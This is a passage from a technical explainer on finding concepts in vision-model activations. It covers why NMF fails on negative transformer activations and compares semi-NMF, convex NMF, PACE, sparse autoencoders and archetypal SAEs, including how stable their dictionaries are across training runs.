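Once a researcher has chosen which tokens to read, the tokens' activations form a matrix $A$ with one row per token, and the next step is to find concepts in it. Two of the classic methods, CRAFT and the recommended form of ICE, use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They fail here because NMF cannot represent negative numbers, and many of a transformer's activations are negative.

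### One equation, several constraints

K-means, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look like quite different methods. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues write them all as one problem:

$$\min_{Z,D}\ \lVert A-ZD\rVert_F^2$$

$D$ is the dictionary. Each of its rows is an atom, the vector for one concept. Each row of $Z$ is a code, the list of weights saying how much of each atom one token contains. The double bars with the small $F$ and the square mean the sum of all squared entries, so the aim is to rebuild every token as closely as possible from a weighted sum of atoms. The methods differ only in what they allow $Z$ and $D$ to be:

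| Method | Codes $Z$ | Atoms $D$ | Can fit negative activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | a single 1 per token, otherwise 0 | free | yes |
| PCA (one option in ICE) | free | perpendicular, length 1 | yes |
| NMF (CRAFT, and ICE's preferred option) | never negative | never negative | no |
| Semi-NMF | never negative | free | yes |
| Convex NMF | never negative | weighted averages of real tokens | yes |
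| SAE | never negative, few non-zero, computed by a small network | free | yes |

Negative activations are a problem only for NMF. ACE's clustering step and TCAV's linear classifier both work on transformer activations without changes. An SAE, like semi-NMF, requires the concept coefficients to be nonnegative but allows negative values in the concept vectors.

### Why NMF suits ReLU

Fel and colleagues state that CRAFT assumes the activations at the chosen layer are zero or more, which holds for any network that applies a ReLU there. When this assumption holds, the constraint is useful because no atom can cancel part of another, so each activation is a sum of parts. They argue that the constraint also pushes both atoms and codes towards having many zeros, which suits activations that have just passed through a ReLU.

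Recent work still assumes that activations are non-negative, an assumption made for earlier networks. *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 work on explaining large vision models, repeats it in its account of CRAFT, and *FACE* (2025), a method built on NMF, also starts from non-negative activations.

A small example shows what goes wrong without it. Take three tokens with two entries each:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\4&-2\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

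The squared entries add up to 35. With NMF, every entry of $ZD$ is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so it cannot go below zero. The best it can do for an entry of $-1$ is 0, which leaves a squared error of 1. The three negative entries therefore leave an error of at least $1+4+1=6$, about 17% of the total, and adding more atoms doesn't help. In general,

$$\lVert A-ZD\rVert_F^2\ \ge\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},0)^2$$

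If the atoms may have negative entries, $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$ fit the data exactly, with the codes $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for the three tokens. The second token contains twice as much of the first concept as the first token does, and the third contains only the second concept.

One could instead make the activations nonnegative before applying NMF. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations, as the example shows. Setting negative entries to zero makes $(2,-1)$ and $(2,-5)$ identical. Adding a constant to each column until nothing is negative turns the three tokens into $(3,1)$, $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$. NMF can now fit them perfectly with the atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but the first two tokens no longer point in the same direction, and the first appears to contain some of the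 second concept.

A third trick is to store positive and negative parts in separate columns. This works for the three tokens above but fails for mixtures. A token containing both concepts once is $(2,-1)+(-1,3)=(1,2)$, which has no negative part. But the separated versions of the two atoms add up to a vector with nonzero entries in both negative-part columns.

The size of the problem depends on where one reads the activations. The output of GELU, the smoothed ReLU in most vision transformers, never falls below about $-0.17$, so setting negatives to zero directly after a GELU introduces a squared error of at most 0.03 per entry. The residual stream has no such lower bound, because linear layers add their outputs to it. Neither the number of parameters nor the use of class labels matters here, since activations can also be negative in the residual stream of a small vision transformer trained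 on labels, and in ResNet50 just before a ReLU.

### Semi-NMF and convex NMF

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (semi-NMF) can handle negative activations, and it was developed well before vision transformers. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) builds it from K-means, which assigns each data point to one cluster and represents it by the cluster's centre. In the shared equation, the atoms are the cluster centres, whose entries can have either sign, and each code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Semi-NMF lets the codes take any non-negative values, so a point can belong to several clusters in different amounts, and the fit can't get worse.

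The algorithm starts from a K-means solution and alternates between two updates. It first holds the codes fixed and finds the best atoms by ordinary least squares. It then holds the atoms fixed and multiplies each code by a factor chosen so that the error never rises. Because this factor is positive, the codes can't turn negative.

Semi-NMF gives up less accuracy than one might expect. Gillis (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that with $r$ atoms its error is no larger than that of the best unconstrained factorisation with $r-1$. One can see why by taking unconstrained atoms $d_1,\dots,d_{r-1}$, with codes $z_i$ of either sign, and adding one more atom, $d_r=-(d_1+\dots+d_{r-1})$. For each token, choose $c$ large enough that every $z_i+c$ is at least zero. Then

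$$\sum_{i=1}^{r-1} z_i d_i=\sum_{i=1}^{r-1}(z_i+c)\,d_i+c\,d_r$$

and all the codes on the right are non-negative. Semi-NMF with 25 atoms can therefore always fit as well as PCA with 24.

This is good for accuracy but rather bad for interpretability. The construction above satisfies every rule of semi-NMF, yet it is just PCA with an extra atom, and participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found PCA's concepts hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues did not test semi-NMF.

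*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025), which applies semi-NMF to language models, argues that the method keeps NMF's interpretability because concepts are still only added. The codes are indeed nonnegative, but the atoms can have negative entries, so they can partly cancel each other. For example, adding $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$ gives $(1,2)$, where each atom has cancelled part of the other. Keeping the concepts readable therefore probably requires something else, such as a penalty on the number of atoms in use.

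Convex NMF adds a constraint of a different kind. Each atom has to be a weighted average of actual data points:

$$A\approx Z\,(WA),\qquad Z\ge 0,\quad W\ge 0,\quad \text{each row of } W \text{ sums to } 1$$

Convex non-negative matrix factorization accepts data of either sign, despite its name. Each atom is a weighted average of token activations, with the weights given in $W$, so a researcher can trace an atom back to the tokens with the largest weights, and the atom can't end up in a region of activation space that the model never uses.

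Ding and colleagues illustrate the difference with seven five-dimensional data points in two clusters. The error was 0.27940 for the unconstrained factorisation, 0.27944 for semi-NMF and 0.30877 for convex NMF. But convex NMF's atoms were much closer to the K-means centres than semi-NMF's (a distance of 0.08, against 0.53), and its codes separated the two clusters more sharply.

However, convex NMF can't isolate a concept that never occurs alone. Suppose the true concepts are $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$, but every token contains a good deal of both. All averages of those tokens are mixtures too, so neither concept can appear as an atom. In images, this might happen when two properties always occur in the same patches, such as the texture and colour of a particular animal's fur.

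None of these factorisation methods is guaranteed to find the best solution. Gillis showed that some matrices have no best semi-NMF solution, and that semi-NMF is NP-hard even with a single atom, so there is probably no efficient exact method. Ordinary NMF is also NP-hard. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's concepts may not be unique, though they found little variation between runs.

### Regions in feature space

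In 2024, Kowal and colleagues adapted concept discovery to video transformers with VTCD, a method that uses convex NMF. ACE and CRAFT divide the pixels of the input, but a video has far more possible pieces than a photograph, and pieces cut by colour may not match what a given layer encodes. VTCD instead groups a layer's activations into regions with SLIC, a variant of K-means that keeps each cluster connected and compact. A region can extend over time as well as space, so it can follow an object through the video.

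VTCD works on the keys inside each attention head. A head computes how much one token draws on another by comparing a query vector from the first with a key vector from the second. Keys are a linear function of the normalised tokens, so they would have mixed signs even in a transformer with no GELU. VTCD averages the keys over each region, then runs convex NMF on these averages from all the videos. With 30 videos and about 12 regions in each, this gives only about 360 samples per head.

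Kowal and colleagues compared these regions with random crops, which CRAFT uses. For both versions, they ranked concepts by VTCD's own measure of importance, removed them from the model starting with the most important, and measured how well it still performed. If the method has found concepts that the model relies on, performance should fall early, so a low score is better. On TCOW, a model that tracks objects even when they are hidden, the score was 0.102 with VTCD's regions and 0.166 with crops. On VideoMAE, which is trained to recognise actions, it was 0.094 with VTCD's regions and 0.157 with crops. When the least important concepts were removed first, where a high score is better, the two versions scored almost the same (0.288 against 0.284 on TCOW, and 0.625 against 0.607 on VideoMAE).

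They also checked whether any of TCOW's concepts outlined the right objects. The best concept for containers overlapped with the true outline by 73.8%, compared with 43.3% for crops and 78.2% for the tracker's own trained output. For the tracked object, the figures were 19.2%, 3.0% and 36.8%. Some of the advantage over crops arises because a rectangular crop can't follow an outline.

These comparisons support dividing the input in feature space but not the choice of convex NMF, which Kowal and colleagues didn't compare with another factorisation. They also note that compact regions make it hard to capture concepts spread over the image. VTCD would therefore be a poor way to find properties such as lighting or motion blur, which DINOv2 stores in its registers.

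### A mixture of Gaussians, and a doubtful comparison with CRAFT

Wang, Tan and Wang (2024), in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, replaced factorisation with a probabilistic model. Their method, PACE, represents each concept as a Gaussian distribution over patch vectors, with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. Each image has a mixture of concepts, and each of its patch vectors is drawn from one concept's Gaussian. Activations can be negative because a Gaussian doesn't require positive values.

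PACE gives extra weight to patches that the CLS token attends to in the last layer. Write $e_{mj}$ for the vector of patch $j$ in image $m$, $a_{mj}$ for the attention it receives, averaged over heads, and $\phi_{mjk}$ for the estimated probability that it belongs to concept $k$. The mean of the concept is then

$$\mu_k=\frac{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}\,a_{mj}\,e_{mj}}{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}\,a_{mj}}$$

This is a weighted average of real patches, as in convex NMF. But the probabilities for each patch sum to one, so PACE is closer to K-means with soft boundaries than to CRAFT. The attention weights can be a problem in models with outlier tokens, because if the CLS token attends strongly to a few patches of blank sky that hold global information, PACE will count those patches many times.

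Another term rewards concepts from which a linear classifier can predict the transformer's output label, and a final one rewards giving similar concepts to an image and an altered copy of it. For the black-footed albatross in a data set of bird photographs, the top three concepts were ocean background, brown feathers and long wings.

Wang and colleagues then tested PACE against CRAFT and several heatmap methods on ViT-Base, a supervised vision transformer. PACE and CRAFT each had 100 concepts. To measure faithfulness, they trained a logistic regression to predict the transformer's label from the list of concept amounts in an image, and recorded its accuracy on new images:

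| Data set | Classes | Random guess | CRAFT | Saliency heatmap | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic colours | 2 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flowers | 102 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Cars | 196 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Birds | 200 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

At face value, CRAFT fails completely on a vision transformer. There are good reasons not to take the table at face value.

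PACE takes the transformer's predicted label as an input, both during training and, as the appendix makes clear, when it explains a new image. The test then measures how well the explanation predicts that same label. It's hard to say how much this inflates the score. In PACE's update for each patch, the label's contribution is divided by 197, the number of tokens, so it may be small next to the terms that compare the patch with each cloud. Rerunning the test without the label would show how much it matters, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing this.

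Even without the label at test time, the measure would favour PACE, which is trained for this kind of linear prediction, whereas CRAFT's factorisation is not. The stability test also favours PACE, which is trained to keep its explanations stable under the same kinds of image alteration. PACE's explanations changed by 0.11 on average when images were altered, against 1.85 for CRAFT.

How Wang and colleagues used CRAFT is also a problem. CRAFT normally finds separate concepts for each class, as they point out when arguing that PACE is more efficient. If they ran it that way, the first number in the list might stand for a beak in one class and a tail in another, so it would have no consistent meaning in a single regression. If they instead fitted one set of 100 concepts to all 200 bird classes, they were using CRAFT in a way it wasn't designed for. In the appendix, they don't say which they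 did or how they dealt with negative activations. They say only that they used the original authors' software for some of the baselines, including CRAFT.

Chance-level scores suggest that something in the setup failed outright, since even a crude summary of a good classifier's patch vectors should contain some information about the class. The cause could be the clipping of negative values or mismatched concept lists. The experiment doesn't isolate either cause, so it is weak evidence about how well CRAFT's approach would work on a transformer with a suitable factorisation.

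A fairer test would be to check, as ICE does, how often the model makes the same prediction from the rebuilt activations as from the original ones. *FACE* builds a similar check into the search for concepts by penalizing the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities on the original and the rebuilt activations. The same penalty would work with semi-NMF or convex NMF.

### Factorising the activations of large models

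The 2025 *Archetypal SAE* paper has a more informative comparison. Fel and colleagues replaced NMF with semi-NMF and convex NMF, and fitted both, alongside several SAEs, to activations from the whole ImageNet training set.

On DINOv2, with 2,000 concepts and 90% of the codes at zero, semi-NMF accounted for 67% of the variance in the activations and convex NMF for 55%. A standard SAE that keeps only the largest codes accounted for 90%. Both factorisations were consistent, however. When Fel and colleagues repeated them and matched the atoms across runs, the average cosine similarity was about 0.93, where 1 means identical. Convex NMF's atoms stayed much closer to real activations than semi-NMF's (a distance score of 0.09, against 0.43). Ding and colleagues' example with seven points shows the same trade-off, but convex NMF loses far more accuracy here.

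A better fit doesn't necessarily mean better concepts. In another test, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each method as many concepts as there were objects. They then checked how accurately the best single concept for each object signalled its presence:

| Method | DINOv2 | SigLIP | Supervised ViT | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 76.8% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 76.2% |
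| PCA | 79.8% | 80.6% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Convex NMF | 76.5% | 76.4% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Semi-NMF | 83.0% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| Standard SAE (largest codes only) | 81.4% | 82.9% | 83.3% | 81.5% |

The percentages are less impressive than they look because each object is missing from most collages. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set, and Convex NMF may have scored little better. Semi-NMF scored slightly higher than the standard SAE on all four models, despite its poorer fit on DINOv2.

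Semi-NMF scored about the same on a convolutional network, a supervised transformer, a caption-trained one and one trained without labels. Once the method allows negative values, neither the architecture nor the type of pretraining seems to matter much for this step. For the collages, Fel and colleagues used a single pooled vector per image, which made the test easier because the method did not have to locate each concept.

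*Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and notes that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited. Computation is one obstacle to such comparisons. Ding and colleagues' algorithm for convex NMF compares every data point with every other, which requires a table of about 130,000 numbers for VTCD's 360 regions. One pass of ImageNet through DINOv2 produces over 250 million patch tokens, for which the table would need more than $6\times10^{16}$ entries. Fel and colleagues therefore fitted both factorisations by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

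## Learning thousands of concepts with sparse autoencoders

CRAFT's 25 concepts per class are enough to explain how a classifier recognises rabbits, but a single dictionary for DINOv2 has to cover everything in its images, including fur, brickwork, shadows and lens blur. Most current work on models like DINOv2 uses SAEs.

Fel and colleagues built a dictionary of 32,000 atoms for DINOv2. It reconstructs each of an image's 261 tokens, which are vectors of 768 numbers, from about 8 atoms, and the reconstructions account for more than 88% of the variance in the originals. On average, an atom is therefore active on one token in 4,000.

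Dictionaries this large can contain quite specific concepts. The 16,000 DINOv2 concepts that Fel and colleagues report in *Archetypal SAE* include dog shadows, petal edges, and one that activates on barbers but not on their customers.

### Why single neurons mix concepts

A token's 768 entries, or neurons, are often polysemantic, like the channels of a convolutional network. Reading them one at a time therefore fails, although it would be simpler than using a dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that a concept may also span several neurons. Reading single neurons also assumes that a model has no more concepts than neurons.

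A model can get around that limit by storing each concept as a direction and letting the directions overlap. Take two neurons and three concepts:

$$\text{stripes}=(1,\,0),\qquad \text{fur}=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad \text{wheel}=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The first neuron responds to all three concepts, and the second is positive for fur and negative for wheels. Neither neuron has a single meaning, but we can still recover the concepts by taking the dot product of the activation with each concept's direction and setting negative results to zero. For a token that contains only stripes, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only stripes remains.

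The trick works less well when concepts occur together. A token with both stripes and fur is $(0.5,\,0.87)$, and its dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The procedure finds the right two concepts, but each at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out. So this way of storing concepts needs sparsity, meaning only a few concepts are present at a time. A layer with 768 neurons has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere much less than three directions in a plane.

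The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and researchers use SAEs to try to recover those directions. In Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary, the atoms spread over many neurons.

### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of a frozen model. In Stevens and colleagues' version, which they apply to both CLIP and DINOv2, a token $x$ goes through three steps:

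$$h=W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}},\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(h),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder subtracts a learned baseline from the token and takes the dot product of the result with one detector per concept (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$). The ReLU sets negative values to zero, giving the code $z$. The decoder sums the atoms (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), each weighted by its entry in $z$. With 768 dimensions and 32,000 atoms, the encoder alone has 24.6 million weights, more than a quarter as many as DINOv2 Base.

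Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The squared distance measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the token. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the codes, pushes most of them to zero. Training uses no labels, so researchers find out only afterwards whether an atom corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

The L1 penalty removes weak concepts, as intended, but it also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of all the others. Suppose a token consists of an amount $a$ of a single atom of length 1. Minimising $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ over the estimated amount $z$ gives $z=a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative.

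It doesn't fix the number of active concepts either. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs with 6,144 atoms and the same penalty on two models. On average, 552 atoms were active per token in layer 6 of DINOv2, and 223 in layer 11 of SigLIP. Researchers have come up with several other rules:

| Rule | Which codes survive | What the user sets | Drawback |
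|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | those that improve the copy enough to outweigh the penalty | $\lambda$ | shrinks every code |
| TopK | the $K$ largest for each token | $K$ | blank sky gets as many concepts as a crowded street |
| BatchTopK | the largest across a batch of tokens, $K$ per token on average | average $K$ | a token's code depends on the rest of the batch, unless a fixed threshold takes over after training |
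| JumpReLU | those above a threshold learned for each atom | a sparsity target or penalty | the threshold has no useful gradient, so training has to approximate one |
| Matryoshka | as in TopK or BatchTopK, but the first few atoms must also rebuild the token alone | sizes of the nested dictionaries | the extra demand usually costs some accuracy |
| Matching pursuit | atoms picked one at a time, each to fit what is left over | number of steps | slower, because the steps can't run in parallel |

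The DINOv2 dictionary uses BatchTopK with an average of 8 concepts per patch, so a busy patch can have more than 8 and a plain one fewer.

A Matryoshka SAE's loss sums the reconstruction errors from using progressively more of its atoms, for example the first 1,000, then the first 4,000, then all of them. The first atoms therefore have to be useful by themselves, which encourages them to represent general concepts and leaves details to the later ones.

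Matching pursuit changes the encoder so that it picks the atom that best fits the token, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. For the token with stripes and fur, an ordinary encoder whose detectors equal the atoms assigns 0.5 to each. Matching pursuit assigns 0.5 to stripes, then 0.75 to fur. Two more steps raise these values to 0.88 and 0.94, close to the true value of 1 for each.

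### Dictionary size, K and dead features

The expansion factor is the number of atoms divided by the length of a token. It is about 42 for the 32,000-atom dictionary and 32 for Stevens and colleagues' SAE on CLIP. Fel and colleagues mostly used 5 in *Archetypal SAE*. A larger factor lets the dictionary make finer distinctions, but it may also split a useful concept such as "dog" into many narrow ones.

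$K$ controls how many atoms can combine in one token. With $K=1$, an SAE is close to K-means, except that the amount of the chosen atom can vary. A larger $K$ makes the reconstruction more accurate but leaves more concepts to read. At $K=8$, a single image has about 2,100 active codes across its tokens.

The usual measure of accuracy is the share of variance that the copy accounts for:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\lVert A-\hat{A}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A-\bar{A}\rVert_F^2}$$

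Here $\hat{A}$ is the matrix of rebuilt tokens and $\bar{A}$ repeats the average token in every row. An $R^2$ of 88% means the dictionary misses 12% of the variance, and the model may use some of it. The error may also vary between tokens. In an archetypal SAE that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2, it was similar for most tokens but highest for the CLS token, which classifiers rely on heavily.

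Some atoms, called dead features, never become active. They are a particular risk with TopK. An atom outside the top $K$ doesn't affect the output and gets no gradient, so one that never enters the top $K$ never improves. A common remedy is an extra loss term that trains the unused atoms to reconstruct the error that the active ones leave.

The share of dead features varies widely between SAEs. Fel and colleagues found none in standard SAEs with 2,000 atoms on DINOv2. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) examined a published SAE for CLIP that had been trained on ImageNet. They found that only 45% of its features responded to at least two of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs.

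### Accuracy compared with older factorisations

Fel and colleagues compared three kinds of SAE (L1, TopK and JumpReLU) with semi-NMF and convex NMF on four models: ConvNeXt, DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. They varied the sparsity and trained for 50 passes through ImageNet. At equal sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than the NMF methods on all four models. In one DINOv2 comparison, semi-NMF reached an $R^2$ of 67%, the L1 SAE 84%, and the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs 90% each.

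The four models cover both architectures and all three kinds of pretraining, so the advantage of SAEs doesn't depend on either.

The source of the SAE's advantage over semi-NMF is less clear. Every SAE solution also satisfies the constraints of semi-NMF. With the same number of atoms and the same sparsity, the best semi-NMF solution must therefore fit at least as well as the best SAE, so the gap of 23 percentage points must come from how Fel and colleagues fitted semi-NMF. Their L1 penalty, which shrinks codes, is one likely cause, since the L1 version of the SAE also did worse than the TopK version.

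The practical case for SAEs is stronger. They can be trained in small batches, like other neural networks, and the trained encoder computes the code for a new image in a single step, whereas semi-NMF has to solve a new optimisation problem for each new token.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

If a dictionary describes the model, training the SAE again from a different random seed should give roughly the same atoms. To check this, Fel and colleagues paired each atom of one dictionary $D$ with one atom of another, $D'$, choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine similarity. With $c$ atoms in each dictionary, all of length 1, the score is

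$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

A score of 1 means that every atom recurs exactly. On DINOv2, over four runs that differed only in the seed, the score was 0.54 for both TopK and JumpReLU, and 0.71 for the L1 penalty. Semi-NMF was consistent on the same activations, so the activations alone can't explain the instability. This instability can affect explanations. For example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one TopK run had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with its match in another run.

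Many situations can produce a score of about 0.5. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues interpret it to mean that half the concepts recur and the other half are new, but the same score can occur when none recur. For example, the three directions for stripes, fur and wheels lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If a second run finds three atoms in the same plane, rotated by 60 degrees, every matched pair has a cosine of exactly 0.5. None of the concepts recurs, yet both dictionaries can rebuild every point in the plane perfectly.

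Something like this may happen in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of language models, argues that groups of features can span the same subspace in every run even when individual features change. It also finds that the share of stable features falls sharply when the model has random weights, so agreement between runs depends on what the model has learned.

The average cosine also does not depend on the encoder. Li copied SAEs, keeping every atom the same but shuffling the encoder's detectors among them. These copies get a perfect stability score, although their concepts now respond to the wrong tokens. When Li removed concepts from the vision model one at a time, the two concepts in each of the 640 matched pairs had different effects.

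Li then applied this test to SAEs from different seeds. For each matched pair, Li removed one concept from the layer, separately removed its partner, and compared how the model's final tokens changed. The pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Li used the top row of the following table to develop the test, and each of the other rows changes one thing:

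| Model and layer | Atoms | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 51% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% |

One cosine compares the pair's atoms, and the other compares its detectors. Many pairs failed even when both cosines were high, including 208 of 512 at layer 6. Splitting explains few of these failures. When Li allowed a weighted sum of all the second SAE's concepts to replace the missing partner, the number of passes rose by only 3% to 13% in the three lower rows.

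Swapping DINOv2 for SigLIP made almost no difference, which suggests that captions do not make concepts more reproducible than label-free training. Layer and dictionary size mattered much more. Halving the dictionary raised the pass rate from 41% to 70%, which suggests that concepts from dictionaries with 32,000 atoms may be less reproducible. But Li trained on only 4,000 photographs, and large dictionaries may need far more data to produce stable concepts.

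The sparsity rule may also affect stability, though studies disagree about how. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, JumpReLU is more stable than TopK, whereas on DINOv2 they scored the same. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that results for L1 and TopK also conflict, partly because studies differ in what they vary between runs and which features they count.

### Archetypal SAEs

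Fel and colleagues proposed to fix the instability by constraining the atoms. In an archetypal SAE, every atom must be a weighted average of real activations, as in convex NMF. This keeps the atoms inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every data point. The encoder and the sparsity rule stay the same.

A weight for every atom on each of 250 million tokens would be unmanageable, so Fel and colleagues first reduce the tokens to 32,000 cluster centres with K-means. Stacking the centres in a matrix $C$, the dictionary is

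$$D=WC+\Lambda,\qquad W\ge 0,\quad \text{each row of } W \text{ sums to } 1,\quad \lVert\Lambda_i\rVert_2\le\delta$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ while $C$ stays fixed. The small correction $\Lambda_i$ lets atom $i$ move outside the hull by at most $\delta$. Fel and colleagues call the version with this correction the relaxed archetypal SAE.

On DINOv2, the relaxed version seemed to solve the problem at almost no cost:

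| | TopK SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE | Convex NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 89.5% | 89.3% | 55.5% |
| Stability | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Distance from real activations | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

It also did better in other tests. In the collage test, it scored 94% to 96% on every model, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK. The hull constraint can't fully explain the difference, because convex NMF also has this constraint and scored lowest of all.

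Fel and colleagues also measured how closely the atoms matched the weights of each model's classifier, averaging the score of the best-matching atom for each class. With 32,000 atoms, the average on ConvNeXt was 0.56 for the relaxed version with the largest $\delta$ and 0.17 for TopK. On the supervised transformer, the averages were 0.50 and 0.29. With only 512 atoms on ConvNeXt, however, the same relaxed version scored 0.12, less than TopK.

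Fel and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for the stability as well. They prove that if two data sets differ by at most $\varepsilon$, two archetypal dictionaries with $k$ atoms satisfy

$$\lVert D-D'\rVert_F\le\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon+2\sqrt{k}\,\min\big(\lVert A\rVert_F,\lVert A'\rVert_F\big)$$

This bound is too loose to establish stability, so the case for stability rests on the experiments. Even if the data are identical, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound is $2\sqrt{k}$ times the norm of the entire data matrix. For data points of length 1, that is far weaker than the bound of $2\sqrt{k}$ that holds for any two dictionaries with atoms of length 1, including unrelated ones.

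### The effect of a shared starting point

Brzozowski and Chung argue that those experiments are misleading. In the published method, $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so each atom begins exactly at a cluster centre. All runs use the same centres, so their dictionaries are identical before training. Standard SAEs start from different random atoms in each run and have to converge to get a high score.

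To separate the two explanations, Brzozowski and Chung gave a standard TopK SAE the same starting atoms. They used the example code that Fel and colleagues had published, which works on DINOv2 patches from pictures of rabbits. The distance between runs is one minus the stability score, so lower is better:

| SAE | Starting atoms | Distance between runs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | random | 0.433 | 57.3% |
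| Standard | shared cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% |
| Archetypal | shared cluster centres | 0.243 | 54.2% |

With the shared start, the standard SAE was more stable and more accurate than the archetypal one. In this setting, the hull constraint was not needed for stability and may have reduced it.

They also trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts, this time on a small language model. The two dictionaries began about 0.88 apart. After 50 million tokens, the archetypal ones were still 0.35 apart, while the standard ones were 0.17 apart.

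Brzozowski and Chung found another problem with the measurement. DINOv2's activations have a large average component, which makes unrelated atoms look similar. Subtracting the average reduced the mean cosine similarity between cluster centres from 0.30 to about zero. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their data, which would remove the average, but their public code doesn't.

The criticism of the original comparison is convincing, since two runs that start from the same point can agree without having converged. It is less certain what would happen on a full-scale vision model, because the vision experiment covers a single class with one set of hyperparameters, and the test with different random starts used only a language model.

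Starting from the same cluster centres still has some practical value, since two laboratories that do so will get similar dictionaries and can compare results. But their agreement is weak evidence that the concepts belong to DINOv2, because a different set of centres might lead to another dictionary that fits equally well.

This matters for the 32,000-atom dictionary, which is also archetypal. Fel and colleagues built it from 128,000 cluster centres and chose the method for its reported stability. Findings such as the "Elsewhere" concepts and the hundreds of register-only concepts come from that dictionary. Masking experiments independently support the "Elsewhere" concepts, but the number of register-only concepts could well change in a dictionary with a different starting point.

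### What the hull may exclude

Keeping atoms close to real activations is useful even if it doesn't add stability, but it can exclude real concepts. Like convex NMF, an archetypal SAE can't isolate a concept that never occurs alone, although the correction $\Lambda$ lets an atom get closer to it.

An archetypal SAE may lose specific concepts more easily than general ones. Suppose the direction for each breed of dog consists of a shared "dog" part and a part of its own. An average of real tokens will tend to mix in parts that belong to other breeds. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of SAEs on language models, presents a heuristic argument that this mixing makes an archetypal SAE give up specific concepts in favour of the general one at a weaker sparsity penalty than a standard SAE would. The argument assumes idealised data, and the effect should fade when the general concept has very many variants.

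Using cluster centres shrinks the hull further, because centres are averages and lie inside the cloud of data. A rare concept that appears on a few hundred tokens may also be merged into a larger cluster. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect reconstruction would need the extreme points of the data, which take too much computation to find in so many dimensions.

SAEs can also be made more stable without restricting atoms to the hull. *Aligned Training* (2026), by Brzozowski and Chung, fixes the dot product of each detector and its atom at 1. On a language model, this made both ReLU and TopK SAEs with about 65,000 atoms more consistent across seeds.

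### Building sparsity into pretraining

All of these methods look for sparse concepts in a model that was not trained to be sparse. Qin and colleagues instead trained a version of CLIP whose output is sparse from the start. They made two changes, adding a ReLU after the final projection and making the output 72 times wider, from 768 to 55,296 entries. They kept CLIP's usual training loss, which matches images with captions, and used no decoder or reconstruction.

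To explain why a ReLU is enough, Qin and colleagues point to earlier proofs that this kind of training, with non-negative outputs, is equivalent to a form of NMF. The non-negativity constraint made NMF unusable on ordinary transformers, but here it is built into the model, so the activations always satisfy it.

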